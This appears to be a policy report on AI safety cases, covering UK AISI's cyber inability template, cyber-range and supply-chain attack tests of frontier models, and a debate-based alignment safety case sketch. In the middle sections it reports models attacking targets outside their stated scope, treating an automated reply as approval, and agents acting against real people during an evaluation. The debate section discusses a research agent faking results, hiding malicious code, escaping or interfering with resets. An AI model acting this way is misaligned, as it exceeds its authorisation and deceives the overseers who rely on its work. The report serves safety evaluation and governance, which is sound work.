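A high score also doesn't prove that the model would make a data analyst as dangerous as an apprentice, because AISI tested the model working alone. A failed inability argument leaves open whether the model is dangerous, but the developer has still lost the evidence for its claim. That is enough to defeat the safety case, because its reader should presume that a system is unsafe.

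### Attacks on simulated networks

Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes.

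Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

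A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It finished The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times. With only ten attempts, luck may explain some of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the earlier checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower. A safety case that relied on tests of the first checkpoint would not have covered the second, although both had the same name.

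Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's next test, Zero Energy, was harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way to break in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI published the results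 on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
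| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. This difference matters a great deal for judging real risk, but not for an inability argument, which must hold without safeguards.

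The other limits concern how realistic the range was. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it had automated protection but no security team, ran with one important Windows defence switched off and older software patches, and was a small network with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

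These limits would help a developer argue that its model cannot defeat a well-guarded company, but the template requires the developer to rule out the easiest attacks first. A model that fails against a bank's security team may still help someone break into a neglected network.

Cost does not rule out the weaker attackers either. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. In the template, a data analyst has $1,000 and several weeks, which is enough for five such runs. The analyst would still need a way into the network and a model without working safeguards. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

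### How a cap on compute hides ability

A developer who uses the template must show that the testers drew out as much ability as the attacker could. In 2026, AISI found that token limits undermine this claim. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, to keep tests cheap and comparable. Older models tended to stay stuck when they ran into difficulty, so a higher limit seldom changed the result, but newer models keep making progress with more tokens.

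AISI first reported this in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that models could solve about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Even the poorest attackers in the template could afford that, so a developer cannot dismiss the extra tokens by arguing that only a government would pay for them.

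McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether performance had levelled off by the time the tokens ran out. They used results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, with five attempts per exercise and a cap of 50 million tokens. Their measure of remaining growth is:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

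The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. In an invented example, a model solves 57 per cent of the exercises with 25 million tokens and 60 per cent with 50 million. Dividing the gain of 3 points by 0.301 gives about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues counted growth below 1 point as weak, and all ten models were above that level.

The template lets testers stop when further work brings little improvement. By that standard, stopping at 50 million tokens was too early for all ten models. Their scores were lower bounds on what they could do, but an inability argument needs an upper bound.

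McFadyen and colleagues also used simple methods. They let a model summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and told it whether it had completed the task. They did not build special software for each test, though a determined attacker might.

The token limit has a large effect on a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured in the time a human expert would need) that the model completes with a given reliability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability for the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The template suggests conservative thresholds to protect against weak elicitation, but a developer who had tested these models with the lower limit would have needed to allow for a sevenfold error.

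A fixed token limit also affects the hardest tasks most, because longer tasks need more tokens. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Tokens tend to get cheaper, so the claim that a data analyst cannot afford enough of them could be true when a developer releases a model and false a year later, even though the model has not changed.

### How long an inability argument lasts

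In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

If the horizon of a developer's best model is one quarter of the length the developer considers dangerous, it can double twice before the inability argument fails. That would take 16 months at the November rate and a little over nine at the February rate. A developer that had planned on the November rate would have almost seven fewer months to prepare its next argument.

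The exact rate is uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

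AISI made both estimates with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which held newer models back more than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI found the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens. A developer who plans around the published doubling times could therefore run out of time sooner than expected.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" labels

OpenAI reached similar conclusions about its own models. Its Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous cyber ability. In December 2025, ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quoted the company's description of the lower one, "High". A model meets this threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits (which use flaws unknown to the software's maker) to break into well-defended systems remotely, or if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions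 into companies or industrial sites.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High. This label already conflicts with the inability argument, because it is hard to say that a model that meaningfully assists with complex intrusions doesn't help attackers.

The higher threshold, "Critical", applies if either of two things is true:

- The model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
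- The model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" this level for its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. An inability argument would have failed at that point, because it has to rule the ability out. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

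Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious about the strongest targets. It concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two assessments may have used different targets and definitions of "hardened". The disagreement hardly matters for the inability argument, because both assessments found more ability than the template allows.

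The second condition for Critical is also relevant to the template's weakest claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues noted that no language model had yet led to such an attack. OpenAI's explanation of the Astra designation fits the first condition better than the second, so the designation alone does not refute them. But Help Net Security reports that the Astra models devised new techniques to solve problems they encountered on Zero Energy. Because this happened in a simulation, it does not yet amount to a new kind of real-world attack, but it does make it riskier to wait for one before responding.

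Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported one of their arguments: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, but it is weak evidence of inability. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and these may have prevented a catastrophe, or attackers may not have tried to cause one.

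### Attacks that no person ordered

The template leaves out attacks a model might start on its own, which Goemans and colleagues called "speculative at this stage". On 28 September 2026, AISI published evidence that this gap had become serious.

AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would, without being asked, carry out supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on. The tests took place entirely in simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

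Astra often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope.

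AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation than when it treats its targets as real, so the 29.2 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. AISI considered it "possible" that the model would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had intended them to attack only a simulated network, but it gave them live internet access without saying explicitly how they could use it. OpenAI reported this as a possible contributing cause. The unclear instructions may help explain the agents' behaviour, but the safety case template assumes a human attacker, and this incident did not involve one.

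An inability argument could in principle cover these cases, because if a model cannot carry out an attack, it does not matter who wants the attack. But the template measures uplift to a person's skill, which has no clear meaning when no person is involved. Its budgets also become irrelevant, because a model working inside an AI company may have far more computing power than a data analyst could buy.

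If a model has the ability, the developer needs evidence about what it will do, and that evidence can vary with the test. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. The tests measured different kinds of misbehaviour, so both results can be correct, but a developer who relied only on OpenAI's test would have thought Astra was safer.

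### Models that are still weak enough

Under the template, a developer can make an inability argument only for a model that fails tasks much easier than the hardest test, even when testers spend as much as the attacker could. Failing the hardest test is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet OpenAI rates it High.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably already too strong for the inability argument to hold. In July 2026, AISI found that they were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It judged one of them similar on individual exercises to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. AISI had noted in March that the leading models of that period could frequently complete apprentice-level tasks.

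The argument remains plausible for small models, models trained for a narrow purpose, and others about as capable as the best of 2024, which could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Their developers should still test them with large token budgets and show that the score levels off far below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off in this way on The Last Ones, and McFadyen and colleagues thought the model had reached the limit of its ability. But its score on individual exercises was still rising at the token cap. Its developer might be able to argue that it cannot carry out a long attack on a network, but not that it cannot help with a single step.

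Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, its developer has to defend two other claims. One is that safeguards stop people from getting harmful help, the kind of argument AISI set out in its 2025 example on misuse. The other is that the model will not attack on its own, or that monitoring would stop it in time. OpenAI took this approach with Astra, acknowledging both dangers and concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

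Some of its evidence shows how much this kind of argument depends on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The filters, account checks and monitoring must catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

A safety case would be much harder to make for an equally capable open-weight model, because users run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them or suspend their accounts.

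## What does the paper on safety cases as a scalable approach propose?

In February 2025, Benjamin Hilton, Marie Buhl, Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving argued in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to the people who decide whether to release a model or judge the reasons for releasing it. Those decisions still have to be made when a model is too capable for an inability argument. The paper covers how companies could use safety cases, whereas the cyber template dealt with what one might contain.

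Buhl and colleagues write on AISI's blog that a developer putting its framework into practice needs the three basic parts of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

Precise claims matter because the same evidence can support one claim and not another. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests in a test. That is good evidence that it usually refuses, but poor evidence that a determined criminal cannot get help. If each new wording had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a criminal who tried 100 wordings would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative. If a company calls its model "safe" without saying which claim it means, readers cannot judge whether the test supports it.

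### How frameworks and safety cases fit together

According to the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, a developer sets out its safety framework before it develops the model. A safety case applies that framework to a particular system once the system exists.

AISI published a companion paper on frameworks at about the same time. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, summarised what companies, governments and researchers then thought about how to write one. They divided a framework into three core areas, and a safety case can do a corresponding job in each:

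- **Risk identification and assessment:** the framework names the dangers and sets the thresholds, and the safety case shows where this model stands.
- **Risk mitigation:** the framework describes the safeguards the company will use, and the safety case argues that they work for this model in this product.
- **Governance:** the framework says who may approve a release, and the safety case gives those people the reasons for and against it.

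In AISI's blog post, the main purpose of a safety case is to test a system against its developer's framework. This leaves out justifying the framework itself, which Buhl and colleagues had asked for in 2024. A safety case could therefore correctly show that a dangerous model had met its company's standard.

That standard varies from company to company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes differences in how frameworks define risk levels, how often they require evaluations, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Companies also promise different responses. For example, some may commit to deleting a dangerous model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), while others commit only to pausing development. Two developers could therefore write equally sound safety cases about equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions.

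METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores in their policies, unlike most developers. Scores make compliance easy to check, but someone still has to show that a low score means the model poses little danger.

Frameworks also change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. A safety case written before such a change would not cover the new risks, so the developer would have to extend it even if the model had stayed the same.

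### The review loop

A diagram in AISI's blog post shows how a safety case is reviewed. A writer sends the case to a red team, which either rejects it with feedback or approves it and sends it to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can also reject it with feedback, so a case leads to a decision only if both approve it.

The red team in this procedure attacks the safety case itself. It might find a claim that the evidence does not support, or a defeater that the writer never answered. AISI noted in its founding post that one of Google DeepMind's mitigation levels already called for something similar, a "safety case with red team validation".

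Reviewers are necessary partly because the people writing a safety case may persuade themselves that the model is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, a LessWrong post that collects researchers' opinions, quotes Ryan Greenblatt's concern that writing safety cases puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". Joshua Clymer, first author of the 2024 classification of safety arguments, had a better experience because thinking about safety cases made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur after release.

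Both could be right, because Clymer was thinking about safety cases in general, while an employee who writes one for a real product may face a launch date and a manager who wants a particular answer. A red team whose job is to find faults can counteract that pressure, as long as it does not report to the same manager.

In the diagram, a case that the red team rejects never reaches the decision-maker, which in effect gives the red team a veto. But an executive who wants to release a model can still bypass this process. After several rejections, a writer may also learn what the red team tends to notice and revise the document until the objections stop, without making the model safer. A company could reduce this risk by giving the final version to reviewers who have not seen the earlier ones.

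### Three decisions that a safety case could inform

Buhl and colleagues give three examples of how a company might use a safety case. In the first, the company wants to make sure an upcoming system meets the commitments in its framework. The company writes a safety case, which it can send to a third party for red-teaming. If the model is weak enough, the cyber inability template could supply part of the argument.

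In the second example, an engineering team is making a smaller decision, whether to fine-tune a model to refuse requests about how to steal money from a bank. If the developer updates a safety case throughout development, the team can consult it. If the whole argument for safety depends on the model refusing to help with fraud, the fine-tuning supports that argument. The extra refusals matter less if the case instead shows that the model's advice is no better than a web search. The team would also need to check whether the fine-tuning had changed the model enough to make earlier test results out of date.

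In the third example, someone posts a jailbreak on social media after the model's release. The company's incident response team reviews the safety case from the time of release to decide whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. If the case was based on the assumption that jailbreaks would appear and relied on account monitoring to catch the people who use them, the safeguards may still be adequate. If it rested on the claim that jailbreaks would be too hard to find, the post is a defeater of that claim.

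Clymer describes an argument of this kind in the LessWrong post. He cites thousands of hours of red-teaming as evidence that jailbreaks for Anthropic's models are hard to find. Criminals might buy one, but the company can watch the black markets and may be able to fix the flaw before the criminals benefit much. That argument depends on how fast the company reacts, so the response team would have to compare how long it needs to fix a flaw with how long a criminal needs to do harm.

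All three examples mainly concern decisions inside a company, where Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases would be most useful at first. They imagined that developers might later share the cases with third parties or publish them in some form, as developers already do with model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

This would help businesses that build products on someone else's model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that these businesses would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that frontier developers do not make one available. A hospital that adds a chatbot to its booking system, for example, would have to argue that the whole product is safe without having the developer's full safety argument for the model, which is the product's most complicated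 part.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge, set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gave companies until the next AI summit to publish their frameworks. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, the day AISI released its paper. The pledge had gained its latest signatories three days earlier.

The commitments do not mention safety cases. Goemans and colleagues had called safety cases "consistent with" them, and Hilton and colleagues explained how safety cases can support them. The table below summarises the eight commitments, based on the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in the policy archive AGORA. The last column is an inference from the commitments' wording.

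| Commitment | What the company promises | How a safety case could help |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, considering its abilities, setting and safeguards | It combines these in one argument |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed them | It shows where the model stands, but does not justify the threshold unless the developer adds that argument |
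| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | It checks the explanation against a particular system |
| IV | To continue only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds | It gives reasons that other people can examine |
| V | To keep improving its methods | It shows which steps lack good evidence |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and resources | The review loop needs a named writer, red team and decision-maker |
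| VII | To be open with the public and share sensitive details with trusted bodies | The company can publish part of it and give a government the rest |
| VIII | To explain what part outsiders play | Outsiders can serve as the red team |

Commitment IV is the clearest example of what a safety case could add. Suppose a company's framework sets a threshold at the ability to make a data analyst as dangerous as a cybersecurity apprentice, and the company's new model crosses that threshold. The company may release the model only if the "residual risks", the risks that remain after safeguards, stay below the threshold.

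This threshold describes an ability, which a filter that blocks harmful requests does not remove. The company therefore has to restate the threshold as a claim about the risk that remains after safeguards. For example, it might claim that a data analyst who uses the model through the company's website will not get enough help to attack as effectively as an apprentice.

The writer then divides this into narrower claims that the filter blocks most harmful requests, that staff suspend the accounts of people who keep trying, and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter. In this invented example, the writer supports the first claim with a test in which the filter stopped 98 of 100 attacks in English. The red team rejects the case because nobody tested other languages. In a new test, the filter stops only 71 of 100 attacks in Portuguese.

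The company can improve the filter and test it again. It can also restrict the model to customers whose identities it has checked, which would change the claim and require different evidence. If these measures cannot keep the risk below the threshold, commitment IV forbids the company to deploy the model "at all".

Without a safety case, the company could assess the residual risk in a short meeting and leave no record of its reasoning. The safety case let the red team see that the evidence covered only English. But a safety case does not make a company keep its commitments, which are voluntary, and the company chooses its own threshold, reviewers and decision-maker.

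An outside reviewer also needs a published framework to test a model against. All three Chinese companies were among the signatories that still had none in late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Commitment I also covers the period before release, when companies train models and use them internally. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development. A company that writes its safety case just before release would miss these risks, so the evolving case in AISI's fine-tuning example is more useful than one started at the end.

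### What "scalable" means

In AISI's work on safety cases, "scalable" refers mainly to the growing capability of AI systems. The 2024 paper by Buhl and colleagues says that developers could apply safety cases now and scale them to "much more capable future systems". The method stays the same, but the argument and evidence change. If a model becomes too capable for the cyber inability argument, its developer can replace that argument with one about safeguards and still send the new safety case through the same review loop.

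However, a good argument may not exist for every future model. Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already produce rudimentary safety cases from their frameworks. Like Clymer and his co-authors, they expected safety cases for stronger systems to require research breakthroughs.

In the LessWrong post, Clymer suggests how a safety argument might extend to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Developers would begin with a system they trust on a limited set of tasks because it behaved well on similar ones and they have reason to think it was not faking. One of those tasks would be to build a more capable successor and give credible assurance that it is safe. Each successor would do the same for the next. People would not need to understand directly why the last system was safe, as long as they had set up the first one correctly and each step preserved their trust.

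Clymer thinks this could justify more than 90 per cent confidence, though he acknowledges that many disagree. Even if each of ten handovers in the chain had an independent 99 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all ten did would be only about 90 per cent. An early mistake could also corrupt every later judgement, because each system evaluates the next. Clymer does not expect companies to offer high assurance against extinction-level risks for at least five years.

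Greenblatt doubts that developers will have that long. He thinks that if very powerful AI arrives within about four years, they are unlikely to secure their models well enough or sufficiently reduce the risk from models that scheme. He also thinks companies are unlikely to slow down voluntarily if they cannot make a strong safety case. If he is right, even a method that scales in principle could fail to influence the decisions where it matters most.

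Safety cases scale less easily with the number of products. An anonymous expert in the LessWrong post points out that general-purpose models have so many uses that developers would need many safety cases, and good ones take a lot of work. A company that released four models a year in five settings would need twenty safety cases a year. It could reuse parts of the argument, but it would have to check that the old evidence still applied to each new model and setting.

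## What do the later sketches on alignment and misuse argue?

In 2025 AISI published three safety case sketches for models that are already capable enough to do harm. *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, from January, covers measures that would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried. Two more followed in May. One argues that training could make a model honest enough to work as a researcher inside an AI company, and the other argues that safeguards could keep the misuse of an AI assistant below an acceptable level.

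Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the argument about honesty in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They describe it as the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, which they call an alignment argument, and the first to rely mainly on theory about training instead of test results. They do not think a developer could use it yet, because the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

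### An AI researcher in an offline data centre

The imagined system is a language model, slightly better than people at many tasks, that a company uses for its own AI research. One copy, the "oracle", helps staff plan experiments but cannot run code, and the company monitors its conversations. Another copy, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and it may use the machines in any way for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. In that time it does one to two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre.

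The main argument covers only the agent. A complete case would need a similar argument for the oracle, which might manipulate or blackmail staff. It would also need to show that the two copies are no more dangerous together.

The agent could return false research, hide malicious code in its output, or escape from the data centre. Buhl and colleagues examine only the first danger in detail. A faked result could do lasting damage if the company relied on it to decide how to make its next model safe.

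### Training by debate

Companies train models partly by rewarding answers that people consider good. This stops working when people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which model gets the reward. If it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one, both models should learn to be honest.

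The debaters break a claim into smaller ones, pursue one of these, and repeat the process until they reach a question a person can answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a model that has written a large piece of software. Its critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, then traces the mistake to a single step that uses a software library. In the end, the model and its critic disagree only about which version of the library the company has installed, which the judge can check without reading the rest of the software.

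Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every branch of the argument and asks human judges about every end point. Nobody could run it in practice, but they suppose it would give true answers. Debate is meant to reach the same answers by following one branch at a time. They compare this to Go, in which strong players reveal which moves are good even though they play out only one sequence.

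### The four claims

The safety case needs four claims, and a developer would have to support each one differently:

| Claim | Support the developer would offer | Main gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that efficient models could play this well, and signs that training has levelled off | No way to show that the models tried every rewarding strategy |
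| In equilibrium, the model makes few errors | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as the imaginary full procedure | Human judges may be wrong in systematic ways |
| Errors stay rare while the company uses the model | Continued training with the same rewards | The company must set up this training correctly |
| The setting can tolerate the errors that remain | An analysis of the threats and a calculation | Sabotage may be subtle and spread over a long time |

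At equilibrium, neither debater could expect a higher reward by changing its policy. The theory depends on this because a critic that plays badly will miss flaws, and the model will then be rewarded for persuasive falsehoods. Buhl and colleagues had only weak evidence that ordinary training would reach equilibrium. Algorithms can find equilibria efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is too large to write out this way.

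To keep errors rare, the company puts every answer and action through a debate and retrains the model at regular intervals. A model that had only pretended to be honest during its original training would therefore still face the same rewards after deployment. For the finished paper, the company also trains a version of the model as a checker, holds several debates, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them.

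If a false paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing all five would be one in 100,000. But if the checker misses a flaw once, it may well miss it again, so the real chance could be much higher.

### How much damage can the company tolerate?

The argument allows some errors, so it works only in a "low-stakes" setting, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for one where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let *d* be the most damage one decision can do, measured against what an aligned system would have achieved, and let *k* be the number of decisions before the company retrains the model. The setting is low-stakes if *d* × *k* is small compared with everything at stake.

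With perfect rewards, the total loss over *T* decisions would be at most a constant times *d* × *k* × √*T*. Debate does not give perfect rewards, and Buhl and colleagues add a term for the share of errors, *ε*, that it leaves:

loss ≤ constant × (*d* × *k* × √*T* + *d* × *ε* × *T*)

In the following invented example, the constant is 1, one decision can cost at most £100, the company retrains after every 10 decisions, and debate leaves errors in 1 per cent of cases.

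| Decisions | Limit on loss while the model adapts | Limit on loss from remaining errors | Total limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £100,000 | £10,000 | £11.00 |
| 1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £2.00 |
| 100,000,000 | £10,000,000 | £100,000,000 | £1.10 |

The limit per decision falls towards £1 but never goes below it, because more training with the same rewards cannot remove errors that those rewards miss. Every figure also rises in proportion to *d*, so if one decision could cost £1 billion, the limit for 10,000 decisions would be £1.1 trillion, which is too high to be reassuring.

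For the research agent, Buhl and colleagues count bad actions instead of money. They assume that sabotage takes at least *Z* such actions and that the agent uses every error in the most harmful way. The developer then calculates how likely the agent is to make *Z* errors in one run.

For example, suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1 per cent of actions are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent takes 10 bad actions per run on average, and if they are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is below one in a million. But a hostile agent would not choose when to act badly at random. Over 100 runs, a rate of 1 per cent allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 33 runs if the agent concentrates them in those runs. The calculation is therefore reassuring only if the limit holds within each run and not just on average.

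Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from building on errors it made in earlier runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without exchanging messages, since they use the same model and each could predict what the others would do. Buhl and colleagues do not give a value for *Z*, which could fall as continued training makes the agent more capable.

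### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The claim that equilibrium means few errors fails if a dishonest debater can win with an "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw that neither debater has enough computing power to find. This problem has occurred in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a huge number that is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but neither can work out its factors. Alice still claims that it is prime. She divides the candidates for its smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims must be false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, the rest of the debate is about a range that contains no factor, and Alice wins.

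In prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind for their sketch, Alice, the prover, still breaks up the claim. Bob, the estimator, does not have to find the flaw, but estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. She gains if she is right about the direction of his error and loses if she is wrong. Human judgement settles the last round.

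Bob can now say that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that he has no idea which. He gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but says they can't all be true. If Alice picks a claim at random and says his estimate is too low, she has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know which claim is false either.

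### What the theorem proves

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this game. First, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer all her own smaller claims and her argument is "stable". Second, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold down her average reward using limited extra computation. Alice therefore answers most questions correctly if training finds the right equilibrium.

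An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive results would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If only 50 of 99 studies find that it works, one wrong result is enough. A number called ρ (rho) measures stability. If each part has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance of being wrong. The two-thirds majority has a ρ of 4, and the bare majority has a ρ of 50.

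When Alice has no stable argument, she loses on average even if she is right. That makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the company goes without an answer instead of accepting a false one.

The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so no developer could run it. The theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training would find him. The limit on Bob's extra computation contains the factor 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims that Alice makes at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to break her argument into very few claims at a time.

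The theorem's conditions are also strict. With ρ equal to 4 and five rounds, it guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95 per cent of questions only if the solvable-claims and stability conditions each fail on no more than about two questions in a million. Training might work under looser conditions, but a developer who cited the proof as evidence would have to show that real research questions meet the proof's conditions.

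The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof. A safety case that cited the first version would have rested on a faulty proof, so its reviewers would need someone who could check the mathematics.

### A simpler protocol, and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's estimates with a simpler choice. He can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her smaller claims to debate further.

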